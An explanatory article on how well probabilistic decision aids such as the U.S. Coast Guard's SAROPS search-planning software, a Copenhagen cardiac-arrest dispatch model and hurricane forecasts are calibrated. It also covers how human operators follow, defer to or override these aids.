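# Calibration and human override in life-or-death probabilistic decision aids

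## What are these decision aids, and what does calibration mean?

A probabilistic decision aid is software that estimates how likely something is and passes the estimate to an operator, the person who makes the final decision. Coast guards, ambulance services, weather offices, hospitals, child-protection agencies and air-defence crews use these aids. A wrong decision in these settings can kill someone, so researchers study how far the probabilities can be trusted and what operators do with them.

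When a fishing boat fails to come home, the U.S. Coast Guard plans its search with SAROPS, a program that simulates thousands of paths along which the boat, a life raft or a swimmer might have drifted. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) describes the map the search planner sees, with rectangular cells coloured from red for high probability down to blue for low. The planner supplies some of the program's inputs, including the scenario weights, which are the probabilities of rival accounts of what happened to the boat.

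In Copenhagen, software processes the speech on emergency calls and recalculates the probability that the patient's heart has stopped every second. Once the probability passes a preset threshold, a warning can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which dispatchers could ignore the warning or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle.

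Forecasters at the U.S. National Hurricane Center receive predicted storm tracks from many computer models and write an official forecast. AI-based models were added in 2025, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, report that Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. The public sees the official track inside a cone. According to the center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*, the cone encloses a series of circles, each just large enough to hold two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the previous five years. The circle for an Atlantic storm's position two days ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles. A county official who must decide whether to evacuate a town faces a roughly one-in-three chance that the storm's centre will be outside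 that circle.

### Following, overriding and deferring

An operator follows an aid by acting as its output recommends or as its probabilities imply. An override is a decision to change the output or act against it. A dispatcher who sees the warning and sends nobody has overridden the aid. A search planner who finds the finished map implausible, changes the scenario weights and reruns the simulation has also overridden it. Choosing the initial weights is not an override, because there is no output yet to change.

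Deferral means following the software's output without an independent check. Suppose two dispatchers get the same warning and both send an ambulance, but only one has asked whether the patient is breathing. Both followed the warning, but only the one who didn't ask deferred to it. The dispatch log would have the same entry for both, so deferral is hard to find in records. Deferral matters for safety because a person can catch the software's errors only by looking at something other than the software.

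### Calibration

An aid is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance should happen. Weather offices issue enough forecasts to check this every year. Every six hours, hurricane forecasters publish the chance that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within 48 hours. People choose these probabilities, in steps of ten percentage points, but the same check would work for software. The National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2020* gives the following record for the Atlantic.

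| Stated chance of a cyclone within 48 hours | Number of forecasts | Share in which a cyclone formed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 563 | 2% |
| 10% | 180 | 17% |
| 20% | 116 | 24% |
| 30% | 49 | 43% |
| 40% | 48 | 60% |
| 50% | 25 | 72% |
| 60% | 26 | 81% |
| 70% | 31 | 97% |
| 80% | 29 | 90% |
| 90% | 14 | 100% |

The forecasts were too low across the whole scale. In the eastern North Pacific that same year, the office's forecasts were too high near the top of the scale. Cyclones formed 60% of the time when it forecast a 70% chance, and 67% of the time when it forecast 80%. The 2025 record looks better. Cangialosi and colleagues rate that season's 48-hour Atlantic forecasts as generally well calibrated, though slightly low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day forecasts were too low between 10% and 30%.

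A reliability diagram plots such a table. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows the share of cases in which the event happened, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too low, and points below it mean that they were too high. All ten Atlantic points for 2020 lie above the diagonal. The hurricane centre also draws a second line showing how often its forecasters used each value, which helps readers avoid giving too much weight to a point based on only 14 forecasts.

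The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, summarizes the record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The score also gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, because someone who believes the chance is p and states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

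### Why calibration is not enough

A cyclone formed after about 21% of the 1,081 Atlantic forecasts in the table. An aid that gave every disturbance a 21% chance in every forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone trying to work out which disturbance to worry about. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.167. The forecasters scored far better, at about 0.095, even though their calibration was visibly off.

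The imaginary aid lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Statisticians can split the Brier score to measure calibration and discrimination separately. In the 2020 Atlantic record, discrimination subtracts about 0.080 from the 0.167, and miscalibration adds back only 0.008. An aid can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If it gave 2% to every call that turned out to be a cardiac arrest and 1% to every other call, it would discriminate perfectly, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

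A search map can have the same defect as the constant forecast. If a planner divides a stretch of sea that certainly contains the boat into 1,000 cells and gives each a probability of 0.1%, the map is calibrated on every search, because exactly one cell in a thousand holds the boat. But it doesn't help the planner decide where to send the helicopter. The hurricane cone has a milder form of this problem. Its circles have the same radii for every storm in an ocean basin, whereas Cangialosi and colleagues found generally low track errors in 2025 for Erin, Humberto and Melissa and much larger ones for Imelda and Fernand. The two-thirds figure can hold across many storms even though the cone's width doesn't indicate which storm will stray far from its forecast track.

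Brier scores from different fields are not directly comparable, because low scores are easier to get when events are rare. Cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of the calls that the Copenhagen software processed. An aid that gave every caller a 0.7% chance of cardiac arrest would score below 0.007, which looks much better than the hurricane forecasters' 0.095, but it would not identify any of the patients. The usual remedy is to measure improvement over a baseline that needs no skill. The hurricane centre does this for its track errors. It subtracts the forecast's error from the baseline's error and divides the difference by the baseline's error to get a percentage. The same formula applied to the Brier scores above gives the 2020 forecasters a 43% improvement over the constant forecast.

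### Calibrated trust

Writers on automation also call an operator's trust "calibrated" when it matches the quality of the aid. If an aid's 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and an operator has learned to discount them accordingly, the operator's trust is calibrated even though the aid is not. Operators can also make mistakes with an excellent aid. Some accept its output instead of checking other evidence (automation bias), and others stop using it after seeing it err (algorithm aversion).

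Trust is an attitude, and an operator's actions may not follow from it. A dispatcher, for example, may distrust the software and still have to use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, therefore distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. It also found that researchers have not agreed on one way to measure appropriate reliance.

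Those definitions suit an aid that gives an answer, such as a diagnosis, better than one that gives a probability. A 20% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens, and an operator who stayed put because of it did not necessarily make a mistake. For probabilistic advice, appropriate reliance has to mean following the aid when that is the better decision, given what the operator could have known at the time, and overriding it otherwise. Which decision is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

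### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of an emergency, C the cost of responding when there is none, and L the loss from failing to respond when there is one. An operator who responds pays C only if the response was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. An operator who holds back expects to lose pL. Responding is the cheaper choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

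The right-hand side is the action threshold. It equals 50% only when the two mistakes are equally bad. If a needless response does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. At a probability of 10%, responding has an expected harm of 0.9 units, while holding back has an expected harm of 9.9.

A coordinator who launches a lifeboat on a 10% chance may completely agree with the aid. The launch looks like an override only to someone who reads "10%" as "no". This matters when investigators review the records, because an operator may depart from what the software seems to recommend either because they think the probability is wrong or because they judge the consequences of a mistake differently. Better software would not settle the second kind of disagreement. If an aid issues alerts, whoever set its threshold has already made that judgement, knowingly or not,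 by choosing how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one emergency.

The Copenhagen trial allows a rough version of this sum. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. If the choice were between responding to an alert and doing nothing, responding would be better whenever a missed arrest was more than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless response. But the dispatchers had recognised most of the arrests themselves, and had already sent a full response to many of the false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alert would have caught 54 further arrests and added 1,519 ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept this ratio, which is the one the service would actually face, but it is much less favourable than the 17.8% suggests.

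The formula assumes that L includes only the harm that a response would prevent, which is less than the whole harm when some patients die despite prompt treatment. It also assumes that there are enough ambulances or aircraft to respond to every case above the threshold. A planner with one helicopter and three plausible areas has to rank the areas, since all three may be well above the threshold.

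It also assumes calibrated probabilities, and for operators with low thresholds, small errors near zero can matter more than large ones in the middle of the scale. In the first row of the hurricane table, cyclones formed after 2% of the forecasts of "0%", which on a ten-point scale can only mean "close to zero". That is accurate enough for most users, but the chance of a cyclone after these forecasts was, on average, high enough for someone with a threshold of 1% to act.

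### Probabilities for events that happen once

The probabilities discussed so far can be compared with frequencies, but a particular shipwreck or plane crash happens only once. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the probability map they drew up for an airliner that disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009. They point out that nobody can recreate the crash 1,000 times and record where the aircraft hits the water. Their probabilities are therefore subjective measures of how strongly the analysts believed, on the evidence they had, that the wreck lay in one place rather than another. After talks with the French accident investigators, they gave three accounts of the crash location weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which could not have been calculated from a tally of past crashes.

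Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary. The weights must add up to one, and the analysts must revise the map by the rules of probability when a search finds nothing. They also use data where they can. For one of the three accounts, they drew on nine earlier accidents in which an airliner lost control at cruising altitude. Anyone who gives an area a 20% chance should regard a bet at four to one as fair, and should apply the action threshold to that 20% exactly as if it had come from a thousand past cases.

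A single event cannot show whether a probability was accurate. If a search area had a 20% chance of containing the wreck, finding the wreck there is consistent with that estimate, and so is finding it elsewhere, which was the more likely result. One outcome can conclusively refute only a probability of 0% or 100%. Testing a 20% estimate requires collecting many cases in which the same planner or software gave 20% and counting how often the event happened. The cases may involve different boats and seas.

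Checking calibration takes more cases than one might expect. If a perfectly calibrated aid makes 20 independent forecasts of 20%, between one and seven of the events will happen about 95% of the time, so observed rates of 5% and 35% are both compatible with perfect calibration. In the hurricane table, all 14 of the forecasts of 90% came true. Even if those forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that result nearly a quarter of the time. They probably were not independent, because the office issues a new forecast every six hours, and one disturbance can supply several entries in the same row that all come true or fail together.

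Pooling cases can also hide errors. A search program might give probabilities that are too high for people in the water and too low for life rafts, yet still be calibrated across all its searches because the two errors cancel.

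## How does search-planning software decide where to look?

Some of the probabilities on a search map come from measurements of wind and current, and others from the person who set up the search. The calculation that combines them is open enough to follow from start to finish.

Search-planning software uses three probabilities. The probability of containment (POC) is the chance that the missing object is in a given area. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that a search of that area finds the object if it is there. For one uniformly searched area, multiplying POC by POD gives the probability of success (POS), the chance that the search finds the object. If an area has a 50% chance of containing a raft and the search has an 80% chance of spotting the raft if it is there, the POS is 40%.

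### From hand calculation to simulation

The mathematics dates from the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on submarine hunting for the U.S. Navy. Frost and Stone (2001), in *Review of Search Theory*, a history and critique written for the Coast Guard, include among Koopman's early contributions the idea of sweep width. A lookout with a sweep width of half a mile finds as many objects as an imaginary lookout who sees everything in a strip half a mile wide and nothing outside it. Sweep width (W) times the length of the searcher's track (L) gives the area effectively swept. Dividing this by the size of the search area (A) gives the coverage. Koopman's exponential detection function turns coverage into a POD:

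POD = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

The formula follows from assuming that the track consists of many short pieces scattered at random over the area. If there are n pieces, each has a WL/(nA) chance of finding the object. The chance that they all miss is (1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as the pieces get shorter. A coverage of 1 gives a POD of only 63%, because random pieces overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Doubling the effort raises it to 86%. Evenly spaced tracks should do better than random ones, so the formula should underestimate their POD if the sweep width is right.

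The Coast Guard put these ideas into its search manual around 1957. Few planners had computers, so the method had to be simple enough to do by hand. It suited only the simplest cases, with one most likely position and a circular spread of error around it. Sometime after 1963, people in the field began to adapt it to harder cases. Frost and Stone call a shortcut named Min/Max the most notorious of these changes. Planners calculated one position from the slowest plausible drift and another from the fastest, then planned a search around both, although the method assumed a single centre.

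The Coast Guard's first planning program, from around 1970, was basically the modified hand method on a computer. In 1974 the Coast Guard added a second program, Computer-Assisted Search Planning (CASP), which simulated many possible positions for the missing object. In 2001, Frost and Stone still rated CASP the most capable tool available, but considered it primitive. They complained that the Coast Guard used more sophisticated techniques to predict the path of an oil spill than to find people. Work on SAROPS began in 2003, and it went into service in January 2007.

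The Coast Guard has since developed a web-based version, SAROPS 3.0. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024), a notice to all units, warned that version 2.5 would become unusable because its underlying mapping software was obsolete. Version 3.0 had opened for training in October 2024. Six months after the notice, *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025) gave July to September 2025 as the target for full operation, but planners could still use only version 2.5 in real searches. The Coast Guard does not appear to have announced publicly that the switch has taken place. HigherGov's *SAROPS Engineering and Development* (2025), a copy of a government contract forecast, describes maintenance and refinement of the web version from 2026 to 2029 but does not confirm the switch.

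The 2010 account by Kratzke and colleagues is still the fullest public description of the calculation. The Coast Guard may have changed some of the settings since then.

### Building the first map

Reports about a missing boat often contradict each other. One witness may say it was heading for one harbour, while another remembers seeing it near a different one. The planner sorts the reports into internally consistent scenarios and assigns each a weight.

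SAROPS then simulates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 possible paths, called particles, for each scenario, depending on the planner's choice. Every scenario gets the same number of particles, so each particle in a more probable scenario has more weight. If two scenarios have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and 5,000 particles each, every particle starts with a probability of 0.00012 in the first scenario and 0.00008 in the second. A cell's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the particles inside it.

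In the simplest kind of scenario, the planner enters a last known position, a time, and how uncertain each is. The program draws the particles' starting points and times from bell curves centered on these values. A planner who knows only the general area can draw a polygon, and the program spreads the starting points evenly inside it.

If the boat was under way, the planner marks the regions it probably passed through, and the program joins random points in those regions to form possible paths. If the points were chosen independently, many paths would cross near the middle of the route, and the map would falsely show heavy traffic there. SAROPS therefore links the choices so that a path starting on the right-hand side generally stays on that side.

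The program also has to choose when each simulated boat got into trouble. Normally, every moment of the voyage is equally likely. The planner can change this by marking a hazard, which has a region, a period and an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Suppose a ten-hour voyage includes two hours near a reef. Without a hazard, there is a 20% chance that the trouble starts near the reef. An intensity of 5 makes each minute there five times as likely as a minute elsewhere, so the chance becomes

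(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 8) = 56%.

An intensity of 3 would give 43%, and one of 10 would give 71%. Kratzke and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them, although the choice can move a large share of the probability from one part of the sea to another.

When the trouble starts, each particle becomes one kind of object, such as a life raft or a person in the water. The planner supplies the probability of each kind, which can vary between scenarios.

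### Letting the particles drift

A three-knot current carries a drifting object at three knots. Wind has a more complicated effect, because it pushes on the part of the object above the surface while the water drags on the part below. SAROPS multiplies the wind speed by a factor that depends on the type of object. If a raft's factor were 3%, a 20-knot wind would push it at 0.6 knots. Because objects often drift at an angle to the wind, the program also adds a sideways push that switches direction at random times.

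A data server supplies wind and current data on a grid, and the program interpolates between the grid points. To allow for errors in the data, it adds random variations to the speeds, separately for each particle. Each particle's variations persist over time, with a correlation of one half between variations an hour apart and one quarter between those two hours apart.

Persistence matters because independent variations would mostly cancel out over a day. The particles would then stay in a tight cluster, and the map would show more certainty than the data justify. For the same reason, the program draws each particle's wind factor only once, so a particle that catches the wind well does so for the whole simulation. Tests with real drifting objects can show whether the resulting spread is wide enough.

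### What a failed search does to the map

After a search that finds nothing, SAROPS lowers the probability of the paths on which the searchers would most likely have spotted the object. It relies on lateral range curves, which give the chance of detecting an object according to how close the searcher comes to it. The curve depends on the type of aircraft or vessel, the type of object, and conditions such as the state of the sea. The area under the curve is called the sweep width.

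Suppose a helicopter flies past a simulated raft on three legs of its search, with detection chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance of missing the raft all three times is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.25. The program multiplies the particle's probability by this number, does the same for every other particle using its own chance of being missed, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, which turns the prior (the probabilities before the search) into the posterior (the probabilities after it).

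A map with three cells shows what happens if the POD is wrong. Cells A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a helicopter searches A without success. If the POD was 0.8, A keeps a fifth of its probability, or 0.1. The three cells now add up to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives new probabilities of about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. If the POD was really 0.4, A keeps 0.3, the total is 0.8, and the new probabilities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The lower rows of the table show the probabilities after a search of B also fails.

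| Searches so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A, with a POD of 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A, with a POD of 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| A and B, each with a POD of 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| A and B, each with a POD of 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

An overstated POD sends searchers away too soon from places they have already covered. A planner who enters 0.8 when the true POD is 0.4 moves on to B after the first search, which does no harm because A and B are in fact equally likely at that point. After the second search, the planner's map shows a 56% probability for C, so the helicopter goes there. It should return to A, because at the true POD another search of A has an 18% chance of success, compared with 12% for C.

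It also makes the whole search look more thorough than it was. After one search of each cell, the planner would put the chance of having found the object at 80%, when it was really 40%. Someone deciding whether to call off the search might reasonably give up at 80% but not at 40%.

The program's way of combining legs can itself overstate the POD, because it treats each leg as an independent chance to detect the object. Suppose there is a 50% chance that glare hides the object throughout the search, and that otherwise the crew is certain to see it. Each leg then has a 50% chance of success, and treating three legs as independent gives a POD of 87.5%. The true POD is still 50%, because glare that hides the object on one leg hides it on all three.

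The U.S. Coast Guard is still working on the curves. A notice on HigherGov describes plans for field experiments between September 2026 and October 2027, as part of a project to improve models of how well infrared and optical sensors perform in searches. The Coast Guard has also reviewed whether planners have the best curves for searches over ice.

A failed search can also change the probabilities of what the searchers are looking for. Suppose a cell is equally likely to contain a raft or a swimmer, and the crew had an 80% chance of seeing a raft but only a 20% chance of seeing a swimmer. If they see nothing, the swimmer accounts for 80% of the probability that remains in that cell. In the same way, a scenario that puts most of its particles in a well-searched area loses probability relative to the others, even if no one adjusts its weight by hand.

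### Placing the search rectangles

SAROPS uses the updated particles to recommend a rectangle for each aircraft or vessel to search next, in parallel, evenly spaced tracks. Two aircraft can't have overlapping rectangles, and neither can two vessels. Within these limits, the optimiser tries to maximise POS.

The software first works out how far each searcher can travel. A helicopter that flies at 80 knots for two and a half hours covers 200 nautical miles, but the Coast Guard counts only 85% of this, to leave time for manoeuvring and investigating sightings. With a sweep width of half a nautical mile, the remaining 170 nautical miles of track effectively sweep 85 square nautical miles.

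The optimiser then has to decide how thinly to spread this effort. It starts with the most probable cell and adds or removes one row or column of cells at a time, keeping any change that raises the POS. Suppose it considers these three rectangles for the helicopter:

| Size (square nautical miles) | POC | POD from the exponential formula | POS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 85 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
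| 170 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The middle rectangle is best. The largest one is more likely to contain the object, but the helicopter would search it too thinly.

The exponential formula provides only the starting rectangles. The optimiser then uses the lateral range curves to calculate the chance of detecting individual particles, working with a random sample of at least 1,500 to save time. It shifts and reshapes the rectangles until no small change improves the plan, then moves one of them elsewhere and starts again, repeating this until time runs out or the planner stops it. Kratzke and colleagues describe the result as a local maximum, so a better plan may exist. They also note that choosing the plan that does best on a fixed sample tends to exaggerate its POS, so the program recalculates the final figure using all the particles.

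Any discovery counts as a success in the POS, and the optimiser plans only the next round of searching. Suppose the missing person is equally likely to be in a raft in one place or in the water in another. One helicopter can search one place today and one tomorrow. If it searches the right place today, it has an 80% chance of spotting a raft and a 20% chance of spotting a swimmer. The POS is therefore 40% for the raft and 10% for the swimmer, so the optimiser chooses the raft.

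But a swimmer may not live until tomorrow, while someone in a raft probably will. Searching for the swimmer today and the raft tomorrow gives a 50% chance of finding the person alive, compared with 48% for searching for the raft on both days. This advantage is small, and it reverses if the raft becomes harder to find overnight. If tomorrow's POD for the raft is 60%, starting with the swimmer gives 40% and starting with the raft gives 46%. A planner who cares about survival can therefore have good reason not to choose the search with the highest POS, but the swimmer's greater danger is not enough to justify searching for the swimmer first.

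### Which numbers come from people?

The planner's judgement enters at almost every stage, including several before there is any map to look at.

| Part of the calculation | What data or measurements supply | What the planner supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Reported positions and times | The scenarios, their weights, and the uncertainty of each position and time |
| When trouble started | | The region, period and intensity of each hazard |
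| What is missing | | The probability of each type of object |
| Drift | Winds and currents, and how each type of object responds to them | Corrections to winds and currents |
| Detection | Lateral range curves for different conditions | The searcher's route, and any description of conditions that the data lack |
| Next search | The speed and endurance of each aircraft or vessel | Which aircraft and vessels to include |

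The division is not strict. Planners can draw on past cases when they build a scenario, as the Air France analysts did. Winds and currents normally come from the data server, but the U.S. Coast Guard's undated fact sheet, *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)*, describes a tool that lets planners sketch in their own. Other people's choices are less visible to the planner. For example, the developers decided how quickly errors in the wind data should fade, and the Coast Guard chose the 85% allowance.

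A person must also decide whether there is an emergency. SAROPS cannot check this, because in its voyage model every simulated boat gets into trouble before the end of its route. The map leaves out the possibility that the boat has tied up in another harbour. Certain kinds of call used to count automatically as distress, but under the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), coordinators must judge how serious each case is from all the circumstances. *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the changes as the most significant overhaul of the policy in over three decades. They may prevent some needless searches, but a coordinator who wrongly decides that a caller is safe may never run the simulation that would show where to look.

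The list of scenarios matters even more than their weights, because a failed search can only move probability to places that some scenario already includes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every scenario is wrong and the boat is somewhere off the map. If searchers cover the whole map with a POD of 80% and find nothing, that chance rises to 36%, which is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20). The map doesn't show this increase, because its probabilities still add up to one and its most likely cell is still bright red. The planner has to notice that a scenario is missing and add it.

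### Changing an input or overriding the output

Changing the weights because the finished map looks wrong is an override, but not every change to an input is. If the harbourmaster reports that the boat left two hours later than everyone thought, entering the new time gives the program better evidence. The program's records might look much the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know why the planner made the change to tell them apart.

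The planner can also override the recommendation without changing the map, by leaving the inputs alone and sending the helicopter outside its recommended rectangle. If the crew finds nothing, the program can still update the probabilities correctly as long as the planner enters the route the helicopter actually flew. But the planner's reason for searching there, even if it was a good one, has no effect on the next map. If the reason was evidence about where the boat is, adding it to a scenario would let the program account for it when modeling the drift and planning all later searches.

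Changing the inputs risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose each cell in the three-cell example represents a separate scenario. After the failed search of A, with a POD that really was 0.8, the program has already cut A from 0.50 to 0.17. To account for the failed search, a planner might lower A's starting weight to 0.17, raise the others to match, and rerun the simulation. The program would then apply the same search again, cutting A to 0.04 and making the map less accurate.

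A witness's new report would justify changing the weights, because the program has not yet used it. Local knowledge of a current that the data server gets wrong might also justify a change, although correcting the current itself would be better. The U.S. Coast Guard manual that introduced SAROPS into policy said that its guidance was not meant to unduly restrict sound judgement. Sound judgement includes checking whether the calculation already accounts for a planner's reason for doubting the map.

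## Are the probabilities used in rescue planning calibrated?

Researchers have tested several inputs to the search map against real drifting objects and searchers. The drift tests mostly found that the predicted areas were too small. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing the complete maps planners drew up in real rescue cases with where the missing people turned out to be.

### How to test a search map

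Testing calibration requires an archive of old maps. On each map, an analyst shades cells from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to 50%, then checks whether the object was in the shaded region. If the maps are calibrated, it should have been there in about half of many cases. The analyst can repeat the check at 80% and 95%, because a map may be accurate near its centre and wrong about its edges.

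If the cases are independent, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the stated probability and n is the number of cases. For a 50% region, that is 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 16 with 10. With ten cases, only gross errors can be detected. A calibrated 50% region would contain the object in two to eight of the ten cases about 98% of the time. A calibrated 95% region would contain it in all ten cases 60% of the time, but a region with a true probability of 85% would also do so 20% of the time.

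Analysts can learn more from each case by adding up the probability in every cell ranked above the one that held the object. On calibrated maps with small cells, these totals should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If too many are close to 100%, the maps are overconfident, because objects are turning up too often in places with low mapped probability.

### Drift

Leeway is an object's motion relative to the surrounding water, caused by wind and waves. *Advances in Search and Rescue at Sea* (Breivik, Allen and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers learned to measure it. Early experimenters estimated the current separately and subtracted it from the object's motion. Since the 1980s, most researchers have attached a small current meter to the object or towed one behind it. Measurements in different winds give an average drift factor and the scatter around it. The scatter determines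 how widely the probability map should spread.

Arthur Allen, a U.S. Coast Guard oceanographer, compiled results for 95 objects and grouped them into 63 classes. Lewis writes in *The Drift Of Things* that Allen had studied about 45 of the objects himself, usually after the Coast Guard had failed to find someone adrift on one. Before this work, planners assumed that a person in the water simply moved with the current.

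A probability map is overconfident if it leaves out part of the scatter in how objects drift. *The Leeway of Shipping Containers at Different Immersion Levels* (2012) reports field trials and simulations of drifting containers. Leaving out sideways drift and its uncertainty led to gross underestimates of how fast the search area would grow.

Ullman, O'Donnell and colleagues (2006), in *Trajectory prediction using HF radar surface currents*, directly tested whether predicted areas contained real drifting buoys, using fewer than 30 buoys off the northeastern United States. For each 24-hour stretch of a buoy's track, they simulated 1,000 particles using currents measured by radar on shore and marked the smallest area that held 95% of them. Between 80% and 90% of the real buoys were inside these areas. The rate fell to 70–90% when the analysis included buoys that had left the area of good radar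 coverage.

Even in the better result, a buoy was two to four times as likely to be outside the area as the stated 5% implies. After a failed search, the gap widens in percentage points. If searchers cover a whole 95% area with an 80% probability of detection and find nothing, the chance that the object is outside rises from 5% to 21%. If the area's true probability was only 85%, that chance rises from 15% to 47%.

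Ullman and colleagues also tried a simpler model in which errors in the current did not persist from one hour to the next. After 24 hours, the areas that should have contained 95% of the buoys contained only 20–60%. Increasing the random motion in the model raised that share, but only by enlarging the areas, which would spread searchers more thinly. In a U.S. Coast Guard evaluation, both kinds of model were highly sensitive to uncertainty about how fast particles spread.

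The errors SAROPS simulates persist over time, but perhaps not for long enough everywhere. In 2010, its developers described a setting with a correlation of one half after an hour, which corresponds to a timescale of about 1.4 hours. Ullman and colleagues measured about 1.5 hours near Block Island but three to four hours on the New Jersey shelf. For errors of the same size, the longer timescale would eventually make the search area two to three times as large. The comparison is rough because SAROPS can use other sources of current data, which have different errors.

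The buoy test was also easier than a rescue. The researchers had set the model's spread using the same buoys, they knew the starting points almost exactly, and the buoys had very little leeway. A planner looking for a swimmer also has to allow for uncertainty about where the swimmer started and how the wind affects their drift.

A larger test gave a worse result. In *Forecasting search areas using ensemble ocean circulation modeling*, Melsom, Counillon and colleagues (2012) used 1,685 one-day tracks from 54 buoys in the North Atlantic and nearby seas. They ran 100 versions of an ocean forecast and drew a line around the 100 predicted end points. The real buoy was inside the line only 45% of the time. Judging by the spread of the end points, an area that held the buoy that often should have held it about 92% of the time.

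The forecasts missed most often where they looked most certain. More than 60% of the areas covered 400 square kilometres or less, and only about 30% of those contained the buoy. The model's grid was too coarse to represent many eddies, and it left out tides. All 100 versions had these gaps, so they could produce similar forecasts that were all wrong. Adding random variations to the currents raised the hit rate to 53–56% and reduced the average area from 800 to about 550 square kilometres. The variations enlarged the areas that had been too small and prevented the few enormous ones.

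Neither experiment tested SAROPS. Breivik and colleagues report that its predecessors, SARP and CASP, had "mixed records" when the Coast Guard compared them with satellite-tracked buoys in the early 1980s. They add that most rescue cases happen near the shore, where many ocean models lack the necessary detail. Allen told the boating magazine *Soundings* in 2009 that good wind and current data were hard to find for small bays, estuaries and harbours. Predictions may therefore be less reliable in ordinary rescues than in open-ocean tests.

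Much of the work on drift measures the size of the search area rather than calibration, but a smaller area saves time only if the object is still likely to be inside it. Kohut and colleagues (2012) cite studies in which radar-measured currents cut SAROPS search areas by a factor of three. *An Operational Search and Rescue Model* (2011) reports a simulation in which the search area for a life raft was 100 square nautical miles 16 hours after its release, much smaller than the areas from manual methods.

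Recent studies often score forecasts by the distance between predicted and real tracks. *Simple data fusion from several ocean and atmosphere hindcast models* (2026) improved on a standard Norwegian method by combining several sources of wind and current data. Its score for complete tracks compares the gap between the predicted and real paths with the distance the drifter travelled. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's *Validation of one-day buoy drift* (2026) reports average and root-mean-square figures for daily forecasts. These measures show whether forecasts are getting closer, but not whether a map allowed for enough error, so they can't distinguish a ten-kilometre error on a map that allowed for 15 kilometres from the same error on one that allowed for five.

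Other recent tests use simulated victims. *A^SAR* (2025), a method for planning search paths, beat parallel tracks and a rival algorithm in scenarios that a standard drift model generated for four bodies of water, including the Bay of Fundy and the Arctic Ocean. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) uses the same type of drift model both to predict where a person overboard will go and to produce the "true" position. Such tests can show that a search method makes good use of a map, but they can't reveal an error in the drift model.

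### Detection

The other main input is the POD. To measure detection on land, experimenters hide objects along a route, send searchers down it and record which objects each person spots. Suppose the objects are spread evenly over all distances from the route, and searchers miss 12 within 20 metres of it but spot 12 farther away. Because the two counts are equal, the sweep width is 40 metres, 20 on each side.

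dbS Productions (2004), a search-and-rescue publisher, reported one of the early American experiments, in which 64 searchers took part in Shenandoah National Park. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* later described sweep width as the "missing critical element" in calculating a meaningful POD. Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, drew on ten experiments in North America. They found a strong correlation between sweep width and the distance at which searchers could see an object, which gives planners a way to estimate sweep width without running a full experiment.

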